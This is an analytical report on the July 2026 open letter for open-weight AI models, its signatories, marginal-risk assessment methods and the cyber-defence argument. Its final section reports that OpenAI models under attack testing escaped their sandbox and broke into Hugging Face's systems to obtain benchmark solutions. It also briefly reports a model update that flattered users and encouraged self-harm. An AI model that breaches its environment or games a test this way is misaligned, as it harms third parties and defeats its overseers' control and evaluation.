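# Nvidia's July 2026 Open Letter for Open-Weight AI: Its Arguments and the Case Against Them

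## The letter, what prompted it and what it claims

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is a three-page open letter to US policymakers about AI models that anyone can download. Nvidia published it on 24 July with Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations, while officials in Washington were considering curbs on such models from China. The signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions". Their economic argument is that downloadable models are cheap, keep markets competitive and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argue that spreading capable AI widely, beyond the control of the companies that built it, helps defenders against cyberattacks and may make AI safer. This security argument drew the sharpest disagreement.

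By early August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter, including Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell models that users cannot download. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not sign.

### Weights, open weights and open source

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a collection of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* likens them to dials. Most of what the model has learned is stored in them. Developers also call them parameters and give a model's size by counting them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and can change it by training it further.

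The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore filter requests, watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, and has none of those powers over the copies that other people run.

The Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American that open weight "is not the same as" open source. An open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study and modify the system, although researchers and standards bodies disagree over how much of the training process a developer has to disclose. A developer can release an open-weight model without disclosing its training data or development history.

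A second difference from ordinary open-source software matters for the letter's safety argument. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means "the open letter that never mentions Chinese AI", explains that a programmer can read source code line by line, whereas a file of weights is tens of billions of floating-point numbers that one can use and alter but cannot read. The signatories define open-weight models as ones that people can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". People who hold the weights can inspect a model by testing it as often as they like and probing what goes on inside it, but they cannot read the file to find out what the model will do.

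People often confuse "open-source" with "open-weight". Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) makes this mistake in its headline, since the model it describes, Kimi K3, is open-weight. Kimi K3's licence requires any business that offers AI models as a service, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with the developer before using the model commercially. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credited the developer with consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials, but the press release that Fortune (2026) quoted at the launch says "open-source".

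### Kimi K3 and the week before the letter

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, announced the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Meta had helped to popularise open-weight models with Llama in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had drawn wide attention with its R1 model in early 2025. OpenAI and Google also published open-weight families but reserved their most capable systems for paid services. Open-weight models were cheap and usually some way behind the best closed ones, but K3 came much closer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model still trailed the strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but consistently beat the other models tested.

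K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any open model before it, and can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, enough for several long novels. Moonshot AI charged $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. To keep running costs down, the model sends each token through only 16 of its 896 "experts", which are specialised blocks of the network. The operator still has to hold all 896 in memory, and Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, or specialised AI chips. Anyone can download K3, but running it takes a data centre or the money to rent part of one.

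At first customers could use K3 only through Moonshot's own services, but the company promised to release the weights by 27 July. Within three days of the launch, demand had exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscriptions. The shortage illustrates one commercial reason for giving weights away, since other firms can then serve the model on machines that Moonshot could never have afforded. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July as a 1.56-terabyte download. Willison found seven providers already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

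The reaction in Washington began before the weights were released. On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported, citing unnamed insiders, that parts of the administration were again considering measures that could push Chinese models out of the American market. Officials had proposed several such measures the year before, but colleagues who feared for innovation had blocked all of them. Some of those colleagues had since left. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered the reporters' questions. On 19 July David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, had publicly accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

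Also that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the administration would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and might sanction the companies behind them. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, that is, by training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an interview that American firms should be free to use Chinese models.

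Congress, meanwhile, was worried about an American company, OpenAI. Earlier in July, models that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open models. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026), lawmakers responded with a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI models. Hugging Face disclosed that it had used a Chinese open model to deal with the attack because restrictions on the closed models ruled out that kind of security work. Both camps used the incident in their arguments.

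On 23 July, nearly 200 start-ups asked the White House not to crack down on open models, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Nvidia's open letter came out the next day. Huang, who had joined X a month earlier, shared it in his first post, which drew more than 11 million views. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also shared the letter.

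This report calls the letter Nvidia's for convenience, though Huang himself described it as one that Nvidia had "signed". Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, names Nvidia and Microsoft as joint leaders, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, writes that Microsoft shepherded it. Huxiu traces the signatories' position back through almost two years of preparation by Microsoft and its allies. K3 and the talk of a ban explain the letter's timing, and probably why so many companies wanted to sign it.

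No general ban followed. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) found in mid-October that the government had not put any of the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist over distillation.

### Who signed, and who did not

The 25 original signatories come from most layers of the AI business, with a few from outside it.

| Type | First signatories, 24 July 2026 |
|---|---|
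| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell Technologies |
| Cloud and business software | Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, ServiceNow, Box |
| Model developers | Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI, Reflection |
| AI applications | Perplexity, Replit |
| Sharing and comparing models | Hugging Face, Arena |
| Cybersecurity | CrowdStrike |
| Communications | Telnyx |
| Open-source foundations | The Linux Foundation, Mozilla |
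| Venture capital | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Emergence Capital |
| Lobbying | American Innovators Network |
| Minerals | Mariana Minerals |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) points out that all the model developers in that table already published weights, and that the three companies with the strongest closed models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did not sign. The count of 25 also slightly overstates the coalition's breadth, because one signatory, American Innovators Network, is a lobby group that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator set up in April 2025, and both firms also signed in their own names.

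Most launch-day coverage emphasised the three missing signatories, but much of it was out of date within two days. OpenAI changed its position within days of its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, writing that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing", according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). On the day of the letter its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "glad to see" the support for open models. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that the company had signed by 25 July. Google signed the same weekend.

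The list of signatories then grew fast. PPC Land (2026) reported 77 organisations around 27 July, Willison reported 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the page that hosts the letter, reported more than 270 on 3 August. The signatories included Amazon, Nvidia's competitors AMD and Intel, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Businesses that mainly use AI rather than sell it, such as DoorDash, Spotify and Uber, also signed.

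The letter's text barely changed while the list of signatories grew tenfold, so OpenAI and Google signed a document that describes reliance on their own kind of product as "not inherently safe". They may have signed out of conviction or because it was an easy way to end an awkward weekend, and their signatures alone don't show which.

Anthropic was now the only leading lab that had not signed the letter. Sacks and others accused it of presenting a business interest as a concern for safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post published by Anthropic on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said he instead wanted chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

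In his reply, Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, strengthen competition "at least for some use cases" and give customers more control. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is "at least as likely". On the day of his reply, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 25 companies. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that the alliance wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

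### The claims

The signatories begin with history. In the 1980s, they write, the pioneers of open-source software challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code, and the result now supports most of the internet as well as systems in the US military and federal agencies. They see the same choice ahead for AI. American leadership, on their account, depends less on having the single best model than on getting AI into every sector of the economy. From there they make seven claims:

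1. Open weights widen access. A start-up, a university or a public body can take an existing advanced model as its starting point, which spares it the cost of training its own and the top price for routine work.
2. They strengthen competition, among model developers and also among the sellers of chips, cloud services and applications, which lowers costs and spreads the gains.
3. They give customers control. An organisation that runs its own model keeps its data, adapts the model to its needs and does not depend on a single provider.
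4. They help cyber defence. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to threats.
5. Openness may lead to safer AI, because many researchers and developers can examine how a model behaves, find its weaknesses and build safeguards.
6. Relying only on closed models is dangerous. Intruders can breach them, users can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If only a few such models exist, each becomes a single point of failure.
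7. Premature restrictions on open models would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

They also ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. In a separate passage, they defend distillation as a normal technique and ask for targeted legal remedies when someone uses it unlawfully.

The signatories concede that open weights bring "real and distinct risks". Publication puts the weights "beyond the original developer's control", and it is hard to track down the altered copies that other people make or to undo their changes. Amodei gives a similar reason for his own worry, that nobody can withdraw released weights and that guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them. The two sides agree on how the risks arise but disagree about what follows from them.

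The signatories next write that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights", and they support this with the argument about cyber defence. That argument is incomplete. If attackers use advanced AI and defenders need equally good models, then defenders gain something when weights become public, but attackers get the same file on the same day. Concluding that open weights should not be restricted requires a further premise: that defenders gain at least as much as attackers do, that attackers would have had the capability anyway, or that the other benefits outweigh the remaining harm. The signatories state none of these premises in the letter. Amodei's objection addresses the first, although the word "necessarily" is his and not theirs.

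The claims also concern different kinds of model. On access, the letter advises reserving "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and running small, specialised models for everything else, so the economic case rests largely on models well below the frontier (the handful of most capable models at any time). For cyber defence, if attackers have the best models, "comparable capabilities" means open weights at or near the frontier. A rule covering only the few most capable models would therefore leave most of the access argument intact but directly affect the models on which the defence argument depends. The letter does not distinguish the two cases, and a reader who finds the economics convincing can easily take it as support for open weights at the frontier, which it does not establish.

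The letter cites no study, measurement or recent incident to support any of its seven claims. This is normal for an open letter and doesn't make the claims false, but the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

### How strong the wording is

Huang's post is four sentences long, and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang's first-ever post on X is in defense of open access* (2026) reproduces nearly all of it. He states without qualification that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty". He also writes that the world needs both closed and open frontier models.

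The letter he was sharing is more careful, at least about safety. It says openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", and that AI safety "may depend on" letting more people test and strengthen the models that society relies on. Both claims are about what could be true, so a reader can accept them and still think that a particular release made things worse.

The signatories hedge only that general conclusion about safety. They state the specific mechanisms behind it as fact, and these are the claims that anyone can check. On cyber defence, they write that open models "broaden defensive capability, increase transparency" and allow many teams to find and repair vulnerabilities, with no "may" in the sentence. They state the economic claims just as flatly.

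Much of the public saw the stronger version. A TechRadar headline quoted the letter as saying "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", a phrase that does not appear in it. Other reports made smaller errors. Tom's Hardware wrote that the signatories oppose "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models", but the letter reads "premature restrictions on open models". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, summarises the security claim as letting more researchers "audit code", although the signatories wrote about examining how models behave. That error makes open weights seem more like open-source software than they are, since weights are not code that anybody can audit.

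The policy request depends on the word "premature", which the signatories do not define. They come closest in the passage on safety, where they favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Taken literally, that would have the government wait until an open model had done damage. This rule is tolerable for most products because a manufacturer can recall one that turns out to be harmful, but the signatories themselves admit that released weights cannot be recalled.

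The letter never mentions China or Moonshot, although China was the reason open weights were being widely discussed that week. Its closest reference is a warning about driving innovation "overseas". The reported proposals concerned Chinese models, but the signatories argue against prohibiting open weights in general, so an official could agree with nearly every line and still want to keep American companies from using K3. How much that would hurt those companies depends on the alternatives. An American start-up following the letter's advice in July 2026 would have found that the best open model was Chinese. Nvidia's own open model from June, Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 47.7 on an intelligence index compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, against 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, a predecessor of K3.

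The letter also leaves out biology. Cyberattack is the only kind of misuse the signatories specify, and they base their case for open weights as a defence on it, arguing that defenders with good models can find and repair software flaws. Amodei offers a biological counterexample. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise even in the best case.

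## How to measure the added risk of releasing weights

The letter leaves out a premise about attackers: that they would have had the capability anyway. Researchers treat this as a question of marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what would have happened without it:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm under a stated baseline

Expected harm is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. The baseline is the situation chosen for comparison, such as a world in which the developer keeps the weights private. Suppose fraudsters would steal $100 million a year by email without a certain open model and $104 million with it. The total, or absolute, risk is then $104 million a year, and the marginal risk of the release is $4 million. Marginal risk can also be negative. If banks used the model to block more fraud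 than criminals committed with it, publishing the weights would make people safer. The signatories suggest that something similar happens in cybersecurity.

An estimate of marginal risk can be informative even when the absolute risk is unknown. Marginal risk is also usually easier to estimate. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), this is because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for calculating their absolute probability.

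### The six steps

The best-known method comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but they also included staff of Meta and Hugging Face, which both signed the letter two years later. They adapted threat modelling, a standard exercise in computer security, and they apply it to one kind of misuse at a time. For phishing emails aimed at particular people, the six steps would go roughly like this:

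1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. It might be a small criminal group that writes to a company's accountants in the name of their boss.
2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals sent such emails long before language models existed, and the analyst needs to know how much damage they did.
3. List the existing defences, both technical (spam filters) and legal (prosecution for fraud).
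4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences. A filter that catches phishing whoever wrote it will also catch much of what a machine writes.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against whatever is new, including with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve.

The first step is to specify the attacker, and this choice can decide the result. Kimi K3 needs 64 or more accelerators, so an analyst who assumes a hobbyist with a laptop will find almost no added risk, while one who assumes a gang that can afford to rent a data centre may find a good deal. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that risk assessments routinely leave such assumptions unstated. He proposes that developers describe the attacker's technical skill,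 prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time before testing.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different danger, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four of those six, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, skipped the fourth step. They described a danger without showing that open models added to it. Kapoor and colleagues note that the studies were not necessarily flawed, but were insufficient on their own to demonstrate a marginal risk. By the same reasoning, they were also insufficient to show that the marginal risk was small. The review therefore doesn't support treating a lack of evidence of added risk as evidence that there is none, though people on both sides have been tempted to do so.

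The US government took a similar position that year. The NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the evidence on marginal risks and benefits was too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The agency recommended that the government keep collecting evidence, compare it with thresholds of concern, and act if a model crossed one.

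### Two kinds of misuse, two answers

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. The first was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers had done this for years with "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program large amounts of odd input until something breaks. Defenders used the same tools, and many companies paid outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated the search with open models, although sellers on the dark web advertised products that they said could do it. The researchers also doubted that closed models would be much safer, because looking for flaws is a normal part of security work and a company that monitors its users cannot easily tell attackers from defenders. Defenders could also use language models to extend their own fuzzing tools,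 and they had better access than attackers to the systems they were protecting.

They concluded in February 2024, when Llama 2 was a prominent open model, that the marginal risk was low. That conclusion is now dated. It rested on their stated assumptions that defenders would continue to have better access to the best detection tools and would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

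The last assumption has held up worst. Zhang notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because of its cyber capabilities, and that early polling of experts suggests the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term. The assumption about access has also weakened, but in a way that supports the letter, because Hugging Face's defenders were shut out of the closed models in July 2026 and had to use an open one. The British AI Security Institute has since directly measured how well open models can carry out cyberattacks, so citing the 2024 verdict as if it described K3 is no longer justified.

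The second case was sexual imagery of real people, made without their consent by altering photographs. People had also done this before open models, using Photoshop, and users of a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Open image models made it much easier, because someone could fine-tune a model on pictures of one person and share it for others to use without any skill. Developers of closed image models could refuse such requests, but users of open ones could easily get around the guardrails, and there were already documented victims.

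Defence also looked hard. Many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, so nobody could stop them spreading. Websites could take down the images and the specially tailored models, but abusers could move to smaller or encrypted platforms. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. Later evidence on a related abuse supports that judgment. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

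The developer could not recall the weights in either case. The answers differed because of the tools abusers already had, the strength of the existing defences and the options left to the victims. A general claim that open weights are safe, or that they are dangerous, leaves out these factors. "Low" and "considerable" are informed judgements, not measurements. Analysts use the subtraction at the start of this section to reason about risk, but they hardly ever calculate it.

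### Compared with what?

Even with perfect data, the measured added risk would depend on the baseline. The table compares one hypothetical release, after which expected harm from some kind of misuse is 130 units a year, with three baselines.

| Baseline | Harm under the baseline | Harm after the release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have web search and older tools only | 100 | 130 | 30 |
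| They also have closed models with safeguards | 112 | 130 | 18 |
| They also have a similar open model | 127 | 130 | 3 |

Each of the three answers is correct for a different question. For a developer who wants to know the effect of withholding this one model, the relevant figure is in the last row, only 3 units of harm prevented. For a government deciding whether to restrict open models while allowing closed ones, the relevant figure is 18. The 30 units are the combined effect of all the models, and it would be unfair to blame the newest release for the full amount.

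The middle row needs particular care because it depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work. If users can get a closed model to help them despite its safeguards, the baseline is higher and the open release adds less risk. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. The signatories make the same point when they object to "assuming that closed systems are safer by default", and the method supports them on this point.

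The signatories could have made more of the last row. An American rule cannot make K3 unavailable. As long as Chinese developers keep publishing models of similar strength, a ban on publishing American models no stronger than K3 would prevent little harm, and the country would lose the benefits of those models. This may be the best marginal-risk argument available to the signatories, but they left it out, presumably because they chose not to mention China. The argument only covers models up to the level of what is already public, and does not support a release that goes well beyond it.

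### Small steps that add up

Comparing each release with the models already available can let many small increases in risk add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator lets developers publish weights if doing so raises the existing risk by no more than 10%, and five developers in a row each use the full allowance. If the risk starts at 100, the first release raises it to 110, the second to 121, and the fifth to 161. Every release passes the test, but the total risk has risen by 61%, and three more such releases would bring it to more than double the starting level.

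The sum assumes that every release gives attackers something new and that defences do not improve. Five near-identical models would add much less risk than this, and if defenders repaired their systems between releases, the total could fall. Nobody has measured how quickly the risk actually accumulates. But if it did build up, the rule would not detect it, because the rule resets the starting point with every release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, also warns that steps that each look acceptable can compound into a substantial increase.

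Alaga and Chen, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), separate a "pre-AI" baseline, such as 2023 technology, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline applied. They recommend that developers state which they use and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Measuring from a fixed starting date would at least reveal the 61%, although it would not show which of the five developers should have stopped.

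The problem gets worse when developers cite one another. Williams and colleagues read the safety frameworks that 13 AI organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of the organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to their models' risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI had a similar clause, but promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival. Meta and Microsoft were among the first to sign Nvidia's letter and Anthropic has not signed it, so both signatories and non-signatories have used this kind of reasoning.

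Meta's February 2025 framework went furthest, stating that a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this test would place neither of two equally dangerous models at the threshold, because removing either one would leave the scenario possible.

Williams and colleagues list several conditions that must hold for a second developer to relax its safeguards without changing the total risk of misuse. Bad actors must already know about the first dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely, since models with different strengths can be more useful in combination. Accidents need separate consideration because the harm from bad medical advice, for instance, grows with the number of people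 who receive it. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

Some critics would drop the concept of marginal risk. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, argues by analogy that a virus laboratory with a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month would not be excused because an equally careless laboratory operated nearby. The author first argued that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be a third to a tenth of the total, which is still far too much if the danger is human extinction.

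A commenter showed that the share could be much smaller. In the commenter's example, each developer has an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI capable of killing everyone, and the first to build one has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The author accepted the correction. But the corrected figures make the original complaint look stronger, because each of the three developers could truthfully say that its own participation hardly mattered, even though the chance of disaster was about 90%.

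The concept still has some use, because a developer who withholds a harmless duplicate of a public model protects nobody. The problem arises when a government adopts the individual developer's baseline, because a government can set rules for all the developers under its authority at once.

### What the subtraction leaves out

A wrong estimate of risk can do more harm when a release cannot be reversed. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone determined can find another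 copy.

A developer cannot un-publish a model's weights, so a risk estimate for an open model has to cover the whole life of the copies, including whatever better tools and fine-tuning methods people invent later. Irreversibility also makes waiting more valuable than it would be for an ordinary product, because a developer can still publish a closed model's weights next year. But waiting also deprives everyone who would have used the model in the meantime, so irreversibility justifies more caution when the estimate is shaky, but not indefinite caution.

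Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps work only for dangers somebody has already thought of. Other dangers may not be discovered quickly after release, since people run open models on their own machines and report to no one. Casper and colleagues write that this makes it difficult to track how the models spread and what they are used for, and so to compare harms with benefits. This complicates the letter's preference for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", because an open model can cause harm for some time before anyone can show that the model was the source.

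Marginal risk also leaves out the benefits of release. Kapoor and colleagues say their method cannot settle whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh added benefits against added risks and ignores what society loses when a developer withholds a useful model. In the phishing example, a model that costs fraud victims $4 million a year might save small businesses $50 million. Most people would probably want it published. They might hesitate if the harm fell on the women in the altered photographs and the benefit went to somebody else, and subtracting the harm from the benefit would not settle the question for them.

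### A framework written for open weights

The most detailed attempt so far to deal with these problems comes from China. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) sets out a procedure for developers whose open models approach the frontier in dangerous fields. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, published it in November. Some of its advice is strict, which is more notable because Z.AI has an interest in keeping open releases legal.

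Tse and colleagues want developers to test the worst version of a model that somebody could make from the weights. Before release, the developer should fine-tune its own model for harmful tasks or edit the weights directly, and then measure what the model can do. Testing the finished product with prompts gives only a lower bound on how badly it could behave. The tester should assume a well-resourced attacker, even if most users have few resources, because one professional team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. Current safeguards mostly fail against fine-tuning and weight editing. Such testing is practicable, since OpenAI did it with gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025.

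Tse and colleagues also want lower thresholds for open models. A developer that publishes weights can no longer rely on filters and account bans, so a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level than it would in a closed model. They don't say how much lower. They make it depend partly on how much harm society can absorb at the time, for instance whether companies that sell synthetic DNA check what their customers order. This is sensible, but it leaves a developer under commercial pressure a lot of room to make optimistic assumptions.

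The amount of scrutiny then depends on how the model compares with the best closed ones:

| Open model's capability | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Beyond the closed frontier | The most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release |
| Level with it | Standardised evaluations and shared safety guidance |
| Well below it | Simplified evaluation, with the community and industry governing themselves |

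Scaling scrutiny in this way spares small developers an unnecessary burden, and it fits the letter's distinction between frontier models and cheaper ones for everyday work. But it brings back the accumulation problem. As the best closed models improve, a model that would have needed an outside audit one year could qualify for lighter scrutiny a year or two later, even though it could do just as much damage. Tse and colleagues propose two protections against this. They set "red lines", such as specified levels of help with biological or cyber attacks, at which the developer must suspend the release however capable the best closed models are. They also tell developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. The red lines matter a great deal, because the periodic review is left to companies that would rather not find a problem.

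Models that are neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable go into a "yellow zone", where the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) had given similar advice, because a developer can still shut a model down while it is available only through a hosted service.

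The framework is voluntary, and common practice falls far short of it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposes four evaluation practices suited to open models and reviews 37 open model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

### How much of this the letter contains

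The letter covers some parts of such an analysis. It is strongest on new defences, the fifth step, and touches on existing risk where the signatories write that attackers already use advanced AI. They also concede the loss of control and list benefits at length, though Kapoor and colleagues' method does not include benefits.

The letter describes the threat vaguely. "Cybersecurity attackers" could be teenagers or an intelligence service, and the two would gain very different things from model weights that need a data centre to run. The letter also omits the fourth step, since it cites no evidence. The signatories don't state the assumptions behind their confidence about defence. These are much the same assumptions that Kapoor and colleagues set out in 2024, and they have since become harder to support. Several signatories could have improved the letter by drawing on their own documents. Microsoft's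 safety framework, for example, says that the company considers how much a model adds to the tools people already have, including open-weight models.

The letter's largest omission is a realistic baseline for comparison. The signatories argue against prohibiting open weights and against "relying solely on closed models", so they compare having open models with having none. Few release decisions involve that choice. The developer of a frontier model could also host it for some months, let outside testers attack it, and then publish the weights if the results allow. Z.AI announced the staged release of GLM-5.3 three weeks after the letter appeared.

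## Whether defenders need models they can run themselves

Written out in full, the cyber-defence argument that Nvidia and its co-signatories make has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers use advanced AI.
2. Defenders need models with comparable capabilities.
3. Closed services do not reliably give defenders such models.
4. The weights should therefore be open.

The signatories never state the third premise, but their argument depends on it, because if it were false, defenders could buy access to a closed model instead. The best evidence for it came eight days before the letter, when Hugging Face disclosed that it had been unable to use closed models to investigate a break-in.

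The first premise is the easiest to accept. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to pursue a long task on its own. AI agents also carried out the attack on Hugging Face, although no criminal had sent them.

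### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI (2026) later said that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It had reduced their tendency to refuse such work and ran them without the filters its customers face, to measure the most they could do.

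The test environment had no direct internet access. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test solutions, and broke into its systems to get them. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to separate real alarms from the daily noise. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models. Staff fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

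Staff also had to work out what the intruder had done. The log held more than 17,000 events, most of them failed attempts. They wanted a timeline, a list of the credentials the intruder had touched, and a way to separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face first tried frontier models through commercial services. It had to submit large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It did not name the models at first, but its later technical report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

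The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, on its own machines. It finished the analysis in hours and says such work would usually take days.

At that point Hugging Face still did not know whose agents had attacked it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

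David Sacks concluded that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that American developers should stop limiting tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, writing, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" (models that run on a provider's servers). It advised other defenders to choose and vet a capable model they can run themselves before they need one. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise advises security teams to plan for hosted models that refuse their requests.

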